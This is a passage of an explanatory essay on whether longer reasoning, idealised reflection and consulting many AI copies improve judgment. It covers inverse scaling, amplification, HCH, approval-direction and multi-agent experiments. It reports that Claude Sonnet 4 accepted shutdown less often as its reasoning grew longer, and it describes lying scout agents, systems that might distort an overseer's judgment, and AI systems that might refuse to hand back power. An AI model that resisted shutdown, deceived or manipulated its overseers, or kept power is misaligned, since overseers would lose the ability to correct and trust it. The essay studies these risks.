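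The fall in R1's accuracy is more dramatic, but the Opus 4 result is better evidence that longer reasoning does harm. In the natural setup, a model may write more because it is already confused, which would make length a symptom of the error rather than its cause. The controlled setup largely rules out this explanation because it asks the model to reason for longer.

OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted the distractors but was misled by questions that resembled famous puzzles. Gema and colleagues disguised trivial questions this way. One says that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and started on its complicated solution. o3 did better when the researchers added more distractors, apparently because the puzzle was harder to recognise.

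In a more realistic task, models had to predict the grades of 500 students from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Hours of study had by far the strongest correlation with grades, at 0.73. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4's predictions followed study time fairly closely. As the reasoning got longer, they depended more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predicted grades less well. When the prompt also included other students' data and real grades, which gave the model something to check its theories against, its predictions kept following study time, however long the reasoning.

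Gema and colleagues found that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic problem sets however long they reasoned. They had built their other tasks to expose failures, so their results show that inverse scaling can happen but not how common it is. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may be less affected by the same distractors.

Work from 2026 has found declines on a wider range of tasks. *SubTokenTest* (2026) covers practical tasks that depend on what is inside a token, such as the letters in a word. Accuracy improved at budgets of 256 to 512 tokens, levelled off between 1,024 and 2,048, and fell significantly beyond that. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a similar rise, after which models became unstable, repeated themselves and lost accuracy. It also cites an earlier comparison of long and short solutions, which found that most of the extra length came from models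 revising their own work and that the number of "Wait" tokens rose in proportion to the length. This looks much like the 20-step chain with a poor checker.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, examined whether models reach the right answer and then lose it within a single run. They cut the reasoning at every line break and made the model answer from what it had written so far. If the model answered correctly from an early cut but wrongly after the full reasoning, they counted the case as harmful overthinking. They mainly tested models that reason about pictures as well as text.

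One of these models, VL-Rethinker, scored 70.5% on a set of visual mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately and 73.0% when it reasoned as usual. It would have scored 84.9% if it had always stopped at the first correct answer. So in about 12% of problems, the model reached the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one. Across 4,842 such cases, most of the errors came from faulty logic or from reinterpreting the picture, and few came from miscalculation. Stopping early as a general policy shortened the reasoning but did not reduce these losses, because that also requires identifying which answers to keep.

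No one could achieve the 84.9% in practice, because stopping at the first correct answer requires knowing the correct answer. The score also counts lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random among four options at five separate cuts would hit the right one at least once 76% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most in multiple-choice questions, and they found harmful overthinking in only 11% of those, compared with 24% of open-ended questions. This is a good reason to think the models really had found many of the answers they lost, but we can't tell how many from this, because the open-ended questions may also have differed in other ways.

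### First and second thoughts in people

Human studies show the same mixture. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making*, gave chess players tactical positions that had a clear best move. They used a strong chess program to compare the move each player favoured at the start with the one the player chose after deliberating. The final moves were better on average, for both experts and weaker players and on both easy and hard problems. Skill apparently makes the extra time more useful, even though experts' first ideas are already good.

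Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, found the opposite with strawberry jam. In their first experiment, 49 students tasted five brands that expert tasters had already ranked. Some of the students wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating it. Their ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.11 on average, compared with 0.55 for students who had not analysed their reasons. In a second experiment, analysing reasons also led students to choose college courses less in line with expert opinion.

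Expert tasters may not be the right standard for what a student likes, but the drop in correlation is large. Wilson and Schooler plausibly suggest that when people have to give reasons, they come up with whatever is easy to put into words and then adjust their opinion to fit. Opus 4 made much the same mistake when it talked itself out of relying on hours of study.

In the chess and jam studies, how long people deliberated mattered less than whether they could catch a bad reason before acting on it. A chess player who suspects that a move loses a knight can check by playing out the replies in her head. Someone who decides that a jam is too lumpy can't easily find out whether lumpiness was what bothered him, and reasons about values may be just as hard to test.

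### Running a system for longer than it was trained to run

Christiano has warned that a system trained on short thinking may not stay reliable when it runs for a long time. If training covers only short runs of his "think longer" procedure, it tests the decision rule only on nearly empty workspaces. After a thousand updates, the workspace is full of the system's own writing, and the rule may respond badly to it even though the rule has not changed.

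Suppose one of the doctor's early notes reads "kidneys probably fine". Ten steps later, she summarises it as "kidneys fine". After fifty steps, her whole plan depends on it, and nobody remembers that it began as a guess. A doctor who has only practised one-minute decisions has never had to guard against this. Her aims could shift in the same way. A system that reliably tries to help its user for a minute might, over a week, come to pursue some intermediate goal instead, and one-minute tests would not reveal the change.

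Long chains of written reasoning have become a normal part of training since Christiano wrote about amplification in the 2010s. According to *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), developers usually train a model on long examples of reasoning first, then use reinforcement learning to improve how it reasons. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for correct final answers, while Alibaba's training of Qwen3 also penalised inconsistent reasoning. A model that loses track of its reasoning partway through will usually earn less reward, so this training directly discourages the failure Christiano described.

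The problem of long reasoning breaking down has probably been largely solved on tasks with clear answers. GPT-6 Astra can carry its hidden reasoning through entire games and still solve nearly all of them at maximum effort, which it couldn't do if long runs routinely broke down. However, ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The games also respond to every move, so a player with a wrong theory soon sees it fail.

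Rewarding correct answers in training does not always stop longer thinking from reducing accuracy, even at lengths that the training covers. R1 was trained this way and still lost accuracy on the longer answers about apples and oranges. The reward may even have encouraged some of these mistakes, because Gema and colleagues suggest that current training may teach models to recognise familiar problems and apply remembered solutions instead of reading the question closely.

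*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) compared several ways of training models that answer questions about sound recordings. Without reasoning training, accuracy fell sharply as the reasoning got longer. Standard reinforcement learning prevented this, but accuracy was erratic and longer reasoning brought no clear benefit. When training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy climbed steadily to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, which the model reached with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. So rewarding good reasoning in training can make longer thought helpful rather than harmful, but only up to a certain length.

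Rewards for correct answers seem less likely to protect a system's aims, because most questions about aims have no answer key. Gema and colleagues asked models how they would feel about being switched off, for instance to make way for a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and for R1 it barely changed. These answers are weak evidence about what the model would do, because the questions were hypothetical and Sonnet 4 often wrote that it could not tell whether its reluctance was real or simulated. But a developer who tested Sonnet 4 only with short reasoning would have got more reassuring results than one who tested it with longer reasoning. Gema and colleagues therefore recommend that safety tests cover the full range of reasoning lengths people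 will use.

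## Can longer reflection be trusted on questions of value?

When the doctor spends an hour choosing a dose, the patient's next blood test can show whether the hour helped. Suppose the patient has to decide whether to take a drug that would probably give him two more years of life but leave him too drowsy to read. He knows the facts, and at first he wants the drug, but after a weekend of thought he doesn't. No test result will show which answer was right. Asking him a year later won't settle it either, because by then he may care less about whichever he gave up, reading or a longer life.

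His standard for judging may also have changed over the weekend. If he now thinks a clear head matters more than extra years, he will regard the change as progress, but he would have thought the same if he had ended up caring more about the years. Later approval is therefore a poor test of a change of mind about values, because almost any change would pass it.

### What an idealised self would want

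Some philosophers respond that what is good for a person simply is what he would want under better conditions, so reflection doesn't have to discover an independent answer. Loeb (1995) illustrates the appeal of this view with two examples. Someone wants to see a man hanged, but loses the desire when he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. A philosopher who dreams of becoming a lifeguard becomes less keen after learning that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In both cases the later desire seems better, and fuller information seems to be the reason.

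On the simplest version of the theory, something is good for me if I would want it for myself with full information. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a problem case in which an uneducated labourer's fully informed self has learned mathematics and knows the joy of proving theorems. This self may want to spend the evening on a hard problem, but that has little to do with what would be good for the labourer. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore made the informed self an adviser. He defined a person's good as "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. The informed self can then want to prove theorems but recommend something else to the labourer.

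David Enoch, another philosopher, asked why anyone who bases value on desires should idealise them. A new battery can make a watch more accurate only because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that informed desires are more accurate about what the options would be like. A careful ice cream taster cleanses her palate between flavours, which makes sense even if nobody knows beforehand which flavour ought to win. A desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option.

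This reply justifies letting the patient try the drug for a week so he knows what the drowsiness is like. It doesn't give him a way to weigh drowsiness against two years of life once he knows exactly what each involves.

### Does the adviser have any authority?

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) objects that a person may have no reason to care what her fully informed self wants. Norlin (1995) explains the objection with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her fully informed self needs empathy to understand how this feels to them, and the woman may lack that empathy. If her informed self wants her to stop, she can say that this self isn't really her, and she may be as unmoved as someone who hates chocolate would be if an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wanted her to order chocolate pie.

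Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Fully appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes a different personality from fully appreciating a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could do both would have no settled personality from which to prefer either. Sobel had made a similar criticism, that someone who has had many kisses can no longer experience one as a person who has never been kissed would.

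Norlin suggests that the adviser need only know what the actual person is capable of knowing, which makes the adviser less alien and easier to imagine. In a related argument, Rosati objects that the theory identifies people with their current motives and so ignores their ideals about whom to become. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that those ideals are among the motives. On that view, the tactless woman has a reason to listen if she already wishes she were kinder. If she doesn't, Rosati's objection still stands, although Shemmer notes that Rosati herself is unsure how strong it is. Rosati allows that an informed standpoint can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made us seek it.

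Shemmer adds the condition that the adviser may recommend only what it could justify to the actual person, or to someone she could reasonably trust. If she is about to drink petrol that she thinks is gin, the adviser can point to evidence about the glass and to her existing wish to live. But if she has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, the adviser cannot justify recommending vanilla, because its only reason is that it enjoys vanilla itself. Shemmer considers this the most coherent reading of Railton but still thinks it conflicts with our ordinary idea of what is good for someone, since vanilla might well be good for her. The same problem arises when an original checks the reasoning of an enhanced version, because a strict check also excludes good advice that the original cannot yet appreciate.

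Sobel would tell her to try the vanilla. That works for ice cream, but nobody can try a whole life, or a permanent change of character, and then go back.

### Which idealisation counts?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate mirror-like machines whose appeal it cannot explain to him, and it warns that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether this being has seen something precious or its values have gone wrong. If its attitudes define what is good for him, he has no independent fact to check them against.

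The theory therefore has to specify which changes count as idealisation. Brainwashing clearly doesn't, but some cases are harder. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. Altruists who haven't read it may call it brainwashing, while those it has converted will say it showed them they had been wrong.

Letting a person's present attitudes choose the procedure for idealising them would exempt those attitudes from criticism, and he may also be torn about which procedure to use. Letting his idealised attitudes choose it is circular, much like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. Requiring the resulting self to endorse the procedure that produced it doesn't help, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips may be grateful for the brainwashing.

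Carlsmith also objects that the answer may be indeterminate. Full information doesn't settle conflicts between a person's desires, and the same person might reach different values by learning the same things in a different order. One reply is to tolerate some vagueness. If hardly any of a person's plausible idealised selves would devote his life to eating bricks, then doing so would be a mistake for him, even if those selves disagree about much else.

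Carlsmith's third objection is that the theory makes people too passive. Suppose a man believes that he should do whatever he would do with full information, and then gets it. When he asks what to do, the theory's answer is whatever he would do in his situation, which is what he is trying to decide. At some point he has to choose instead of predicting his choice. Carlsmith prefers to treat idealised selves as advisers whom a person can reject, even if every procedure leads to the same idealised self.

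A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested a more modest use of idealisation, in which people take small steps and those at each stage approve the next. For example, we could first remove the danger of extinction and leave harder questions to people with more time to think. This resembles amplification and is the best practical reply to Carlsmith, because the people at each stage only have to be better judges than those at the stage before. The commenter conceded that even simple steps involve value judgments, and that the approach quickly loses its usefulness once the urgent problems are solved.

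### Two orders of the same arguments

A common method of moral reflection aims at what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes the method as adjusting one's commitments and principles to each other until they fit. This can lead to two different stable views, as a small example shows.

Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients who need it. The kidney would give a 30-year-old 30 more years of life and a 65-year-old 12, but the older patient has waited three years longer. A member of the ethics committee hears two arguments, one for maximising the years gained and one for giving everyone an equal claim and letting waiting time decide. She accepts the first argument and then explains away whatever conflicts with it.

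If she first hears the argument for counting years of life, she chooses the younger patient and later dismisses the waiting list as an administrative convenience. If she first hears the argument that the patients have equal claims, she chooses the older patient and later dismisses counting years as prejudice against the old. In both cases she has heard both arguments and holds a consistent view, and going over the arguments again does not change it.

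She could avoid this by withholding judgment until she had heard both arguments. But she would then have to decide how much each one counts, and if she looked for more arguments to help her, their order might matter too.

Professional philosophers show a similar pattern. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and non-philosophers moral cases in different orders. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone into its path. The doctrine of the double effect holds that causing harm as a means is harder to justify than causing it as a foreseen side effect, so it treats pushing as worse. Order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, and also affected which principles the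 philosophers later endorsed. Of the philosophers who saw Switch before Push, only 54% rated the two cases alike, and 62% later endorsed the doctrine. Some of them had apparently adjusted their principles to fit judgments that partly reflected the order of the cases.

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a later experiment in which participants had to wait and were encouraged to consider variants of the case and other ways of describing it. The order effects did not shrink. A pause in a questionnaire is a poor substitute for years of reflection, but many of the participants had already spent years thinking about moral questions.

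Communication between people doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled communities in which every individual was certain to reach reflective equilibrium. They found it surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a small number of views. The result depends on how their model represents deliberation, but it shows that people can each reach stable views and continue to disagree.

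Training can make a language model less sensitive to the order of options without improving its moral judgment, so a developer who measures only consistency may wrongly conclude that the training worked. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments that it scored itself. On highly ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the options changed the original model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs and the trained model's in 6.6%. The trained model also gave more direct advice. But when given each side's account of the same conflict, it backed whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. It also accepted the user's framing in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%.

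### Judging one action instead of a whole future

Christiano's idea of judging single actions instead of whole worlds would let an overseer avoid most of this reflection. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he points out that a future may span billions of years and contain societies as alien to us as ours would be to the first farmers, so we might have to become radically different and wiser people to judge it. But an overseer judging an AI system's action needs only the information the system has.

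In his example, one of two boxes, A and B, contains a diamond, and the system's evidence makes A 70% likely. An overseer who studied the boxes for years would find out where the diamond is, but the system can only predict a 70% chance that the overseer will say A, so it picks A. An overseer who had only the system's evidence, and thought about it for at least as long, would also say A, so the extra years of study would not change the system's choice.

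The equivalence fails if the system understands more than the overseer. Suppose the system can read a scan that makes B 95% likely, while the overseer can't interpret the scan and still favours A. A system that seeks the overseer's approval will open A, even though it expects to find nothing there. Christiano again proposes giving the overseer AI help, but says whether that would be enough is a major open question. With supervised learning, the actual process of reflection might last only a week or so. He also warns that a system might choose actions that distort the overseer's judgment merely by being described. Persuasion experiments are relevant to this problem.

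Irreversible actions raise a different problem. Suppose the diamond is worth 100 points and opening one box burns the other. If there is a 70% chance that the diamond is in A, opening A is worth 70 points on average. If a year of study would reveal the diamond's location but reduce the reward by 10 points, waiting is worth 90. An overseer who only compares A with B would wrongly approve opening A, but one who also considers waiting can choose correctly without knowing more than the system.

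Some drastic cases don't even require that calculation. As with the plan to brainwash Hugh, an AI system can easily predict that its user won't approve of having his brain taken apart to reveal what he wants. Christiano thinks the user should approve of something so extreme only if the system has enough justified confidence and the matter is urgent enough.

Now suppose one box holds a diamond and the other a ruby, and everyone knows which is which. The overseer isn't sure which she would prefer after reflection. If she can exchange the stones later, a provisional choice does little harm. If opening one box burns the other, she may want to wait, but waiting helps only if reflection will give her an answer worth having. If one order of arguments would lead her to the diamond and another to the ruby, her preference after a year of thought may reflect only the order in which she happened to consider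 them.

Large irreversible choices also require the overseer to judge long-run outcomes, which Christiano hoped to avoid. If a system proposes an unamendable constitution for distant settlements, she can't judge the proposal without judging much of the future it will produce. Christiano could fairly reply that she still needs only the system's knowledge, since neither of them can use information that neither has. That knowledge may be enough to identify the best available guess, but it doesn't make the guess safe to act on permanently.

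### Handing decisions to reflective AI systems

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions and should revise their values through moral reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog is a pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.

He argues that AI systems could become more virtuous than people, as well as more intelligent and faster. He points to humanity's long record of moral errors and thinks similar errors could do far more harm in future. For example, totalists value a population by its total welfare, while critical-level theorists think an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. The best world according to one theory might achieve only about 1% of the value possible according to the other,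 or even be bad. He guesses that a future without moral guidance would have less than a tenth of the value of a compromise between reasonable moral views, but he has no way to measure this.

If there are no objective moral facts, he wants AI systems to act like a parliament of the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. For instance, totalists might have 50% of the seats, critical-level theorists 20%, and people who prioritize those who already exist 30%. He also approves of Anthropic's written guidance for its model Claude. If there is neither a universal ethics nor a privileged consensus, Anthropic wants Claude to follow the document's ideals, as refined by reflection that people committed to those ideals "would readily endorse".

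He would not transfer power at once. The systems would first need to be aligned, intelligent and good at philosophy, with stable preferences that still change for good reasons. They would also have to perform well on less important decisions, such as those involved in running a company.

The weakest part of the plan is the test of philosophical ability. Bentham's Bulldog proposes testing AI systems by surveying professional philosophers and building benchmarks. Once a system has proved its ability, he would ask it whether its values are objectively right or merely its own. But philosophers' endorsements can depend on the order of the questions, and a system with poor judgment may still score well on a benchmark by being consistent. Order can be a problem for the parliament too, since the order of arguments may affect what people believe after reflection and therefore who gets the seats. In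 a follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable, though he thinks AI systems are reasonably likely to do good philosophy.

He can reply that the systems only have to make better decisions than people, whose values will drift anyway. This is a strong argument against keeping all important decisions with humans forever, but a much weaker one for handing them to AI irreversibly. Ideally, he would make an early handoff reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. However, he doubts that leaving power with humans for now is any safer than giving it to AI systems that might return it. Humans who keep power can still hand it over later, but getting it back could require the cooperation of far more capable systems. If those systems' values had changed for the worse during reflection, they might sincerely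 believe that returning power would be a mistake.

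## What do many copies add to one?

A doctor who has thought about a case for as long as seems worthwhile may still want a second opinion. If she can consult copies of herself, she can ask them all the same question and follow the majority, which helps against mistakes that vary from copy to copy. When the question is too big for any one copy, she can split it into parts and give each copy one part.

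### When a majority beats its members

Suppose each copy answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and one copy's mistakes have no connection with another's. If n copies vote and n is odd, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where k is the number of copies that are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. With three copies and p = 0.6, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785.

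| Copies | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time | Equivalent number of independent copies if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 1 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 1.5 |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 1.8 |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 1.98 |

If each copy is right modestly more often than it is wrong, a majority vote of 101 copies is almost certain to be right. But if each copy is right only 40% of the time, the vote is nearly always wrong, and adding copies makes it more likely to be wrong.

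The last column drops the assumption that mistakes are unconnected. Let ρ be the correlation between any two copies' errors, from 0 for unconnected errors to 1 for identical ones. If one copy's estimate has variance σ², the average of n estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting these equal gives

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, even a million copies are therefore worth less than two independent ones.

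This formula applies to averages, and a vote can do somewhat better or worse than it suggests. With copies of one decision rule, it's more informative to look at each question separately. Suppose the doctor's copies answer 100 yes-or-no questions. On 60 of them, each copy is right 90% of the time. The other 40 are about kidneys, which the lecturer taught her wrongly, and each copy is right only 15% of the time. A single copy gets 60 right on average (54 + 6). A vote among 101 copies gets almost all of the first 60 right and almost all of the kidney questions wrong, so it also scores about 60.

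If each copy had been right 75% of the time on 70 questions and 25% of the time on the other 30, the average would again have been 60, but the vote would have scored about 70. A large vote's score depends on how many questions have the right answer as the copies' most common answer. Voting removes slips that happen only on some runs, such as a misread number, but not a false belief that most of the copies share. A near-unanimous vote makes that belief look better supported than it is.

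With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several others. If a reliable test could score each attempt, one correct copy would be enough, however many others were wrong.

### How independent are the copies?

People can get some of this benefit by answering the same question twice. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Vul and Pashler asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. The improvement was about a tenth of what a second person's guess would have provided when the second guess came immediately, and about a third when it came three weeks later.

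The delay probably helped because people no longer remembered their first guess and had to work out a new one. Separate runs of a language model have the same advantage without any delay, since one run's answer isn't in another's input unless somebody puts it there. But the runs share all their training, just as both guesses came from the same person, so we should still expect the runs to make many of the same mistakes.

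Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which can limit the benefit of consulting several of them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) tested for shared errors in more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when both company and architecture differed.

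Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would lead good models to agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. Even so, the result makes a second strong model less useful as a check on the first, because the strongest models are also the most likely to make the same mistakes.

Agents built on one model can be very similar even when they have almost unlimited freedom. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a separate line of work in the project and named it "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on what to write about, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the researchers asked a swarm of agents to make something impressive, each working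 on its own project, over half built one of the same two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

This similarity wastes effort when copies are supposed to explore different possibilities, and it can also overload the resources they share. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. One agent doing this would have caused only minor trouble, but the whole group did it and the system nearly stopped. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

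Anthropic's agents started from nearly identical situations, which is the worst case for diversity. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and some will run on other companies' models. Sending one prompt to a hundred copies and counting the answers recreates the worst case. Giving the copies different documents to read, or different places to start, should make their agreement more informative.

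### Voting compared with talking

Copies can also read one another's answers and revise their own, usually before a vote. Researchers often call this multi-agent debate, although the agents need not take opposing sides. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of the discussion from the effect of the vote. On seven benchmarks, voting alone accounted for most of the improvement that earlier work had attributed to debate. They also proved, for a mathematical model of such discussions, that a round of discussion does not, on average, strengthen an agent's belief in the right answer.

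In a cruder model, three of five copies favour answer A and two favour B. After a conversation, each copy adopts the answer of a copy chosen at random, possibly itself. The expected number in favour of A is still 5 × 0.6 = 3, so the conversation doesn't change the split on average, but it adds noise. A majority vote would certainly have chosen A before the conversation, and afterwards it chooses A only 68% of the time. This gives B a chance if A is wrong, but when majorities are right more often than wrong, the conversation does more harm than good.

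Real copies don't pick answers at random, and one that has found a decisive argument may persuade the others. Choi and colleagues found that discussion helped more when they changed the procedure to favour corrections over other changes of mind. This requires a way to recognise a correction, and an agent faces the same difficulty when deciding whether to fall back on its first answer.

Discussion helps more when the copies know different things. For example, a committee of four is choosing between two job applicants, Ann and Ben. Everyone knows the same three points in Ann's favour, and each member also knows one point in Ben's favour that the others don't. Each member therefore sees three points for Ann and one for Ben, so without discussion they all vote for Ann. But their combined evidence favours Ben by four points to three. A thousand members with the same information, voting without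 discussion, would make the same mistake.

Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this kind, known in psychology as hidden profiles, about hiring, investment and buying property. The agents could discuss each problem before voting. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups had the same facts between them, but the agents either never mentioned the decisive ones or let the early consensus override them, as often happens in human groups.

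This is a good reason to have the copies report their evidence to one decision-maker instead of voting on a conclusion, at least when the evidence is short enough for one agent to read. But the decision-maker then has to notice when a report is false. In a related test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports. Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate as the lying rate rose, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Making an agent more trusting would help it learn from a lone dissenter, but would also make it easier for a lying scout to mislead.

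### A person who consults copies who consult copies

Christiano's HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", takes the idea of reporting to one decision-maker to its limit. In HCH, a person, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would answer it if he had the machine. When he asks it something, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano proposed HCH in 2016 to make precise what a person would conclude after ideal reflection.

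Suppose Hugh is a doctor with one hour to decide which of 40 blood pressure drugs a health service should try first in older patients. He can't review 40 drugs in an hour, so he asks the machine how suitable each one is. For each drug, a fresh copy of Hugh gets his own hour. The copy knows only the question he is given, which he splits into five narrower ones, such as how the drug affects weak kidneys and whether it makes patients fall. A separate copy takes each of these and asks for summaries of ten relevant trials. For each trial, another copy reads it and reports the trial's findings.

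The copies then pass their answers back up. The copy responsible for kidneys combines ten summaries into one judgment, the copy responsible for the drug combines five judgments, and the original Hugh reads 40 short reports. He spends a minute on each, which leaves him 20 minutes to choose. The whole process uses 1 + 40 + 200 + 2,000 = 2,241 hours of work. One doctor would need more than a year of 40-hour weeks to do it, but here nobody works more than an hour.

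Most of the skill lies in choosing the questions. If the original Hugh forgets to ask about drugs in combination, he may choose badly even with 40 excellent reports on single drugs. The copies share his habits, so they are likely to overlook what he overlooks.

Copies are also limited by having to send short messages. Christiano suggests letting a message include pointers to other agents as well as words. Instead of sending a 500-page review, a copy can say which agent holds it, and the recipient can ask that agent about the relevant part. The agents can also form a data structure, in which some store facts and others track who stores what. No agent then has to read everything, although some agent must still know what to ask for.

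The number of copies grows very quickly with depth. If each copy asks ten questions and the process has ten levels below Hugh, the bottom level alone contains ten billion people, more than the population of the Earth. HCH is therefore an ideal to approximate. Iterated amplification alternates amplification with distillation. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree but needs only one Hugh, because the system trained in the previous round stands in for everyone below him.

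### More than one answer can fit the definition

HCH is defined in terms of itself, so the definition may not pick out a single set of answers. Let M be the machine's answers to all possible questions, and F(M) the answers Hugh would give if he had a machine with those answers. The definition requires that M = F(M), which makes M a fixed point of F. A function can have one fixed point, several or none.

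More than one machine can satisfy the definition. Suppose a lazy Hugh, when asked whether salt is more soluble than sugar, puts that question to the machine and repeats its reply. His answer then matches the machine's whether it says yes or no, so either reply satisfies the definition, and nothing in the definition favours the true one. If Hugh is contrary and always gives the opposite of the machine's reply, neither a consistent yes nor a consistent no satisfies the definition. Only a machine that answers at random, saying yes half the time, would match him.

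This problem does not arise for a question if every branch of its tree ends. The copies at the bottom consult no one, so their answers are the same in every fixed point. The copies one level up therefore always receive the same replies and give the same answers, and so on up to the top. Requiring each sub-question to be easier than the question it came from would guarantee that every branch ends, if "easier" could be defined so that no chain of ever easier questions goes on forever.

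We can also build HCH from the bottom up, starting with a machine that never outputs anything. Each later machine gives the answers Hugh would give if he could consult the previous one. Christiano claims that under some simple assumptions this sequence converges to a fixed point very similar to HCH. The assumptions have to ensure that the first machine gradually stops affecting the result.

For instance, suppose Hugh has a 10% chance at each level of looking up the solubility figures himself, and otherwise passes the question on. After 50 levels, the chance that nobody has looked them up is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. But if every copy that doesn't answer alone asks two questions instead of one, the tree is certain to end only when each copy has at least a 50% chance of answering alone.

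A completely lazy Hugh who starts from the silent machine gets silence at every level, which is useless but fairly safe. Training may be riskier, because an imperfect imitation of Hugh could acquire a confident wrong answer. If Hugh checks his belief about salt with the system and the system repeats what it learned from him, each will seem to confirm the other. The mistake is then also a fixed point, so further rounds of the same procedure won't remove it. To correct it, Hugh has to go back to the solubility figures or other evidence that doesn't depend on the system's answer.

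### A relativity textbook by people who don't know calculus

The drug review is fairly easy to split up, because someone can understand one trial without understanding the others. Christiano's relativity textbook is much harder to split up, because the copies who write it last only a day each and have never learned calculus, which Einstein's theory of gravity uses throughout.

It may be impossible to teach this person general relativity in a day, however good the lessons. In that case, the natural plan of having one copy learn the theory and then write the book or direct the others would fail. The understanding would have to be spread over many copies, none of whom understands the theory, and they would still have to produce individual sentences that explain it correctly. Christiano called this a hard problem and did not claim to have solved it. The problem matters beyond textbooks because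 if even HCH can't do something, the amplification procedure that leads to HCH can't reach a rule that does it.

The limit remains even if each copy leaves notes for the next. Suppose each copy has ten working hours and can learn in one hour what took earlier copies ten hours to discover. The first copy spends all ten hours on new work, and the second spends one hour reading and nine on new work. Once the notes contain about 100 hours of discoveries, reading them takes all ten hours. Better notes raise the limit but don't remove it. One commenter on a later discussion of the problem imagined a scientist who needs a week to absorb everything discovered so far and then vanishes before adding anything.

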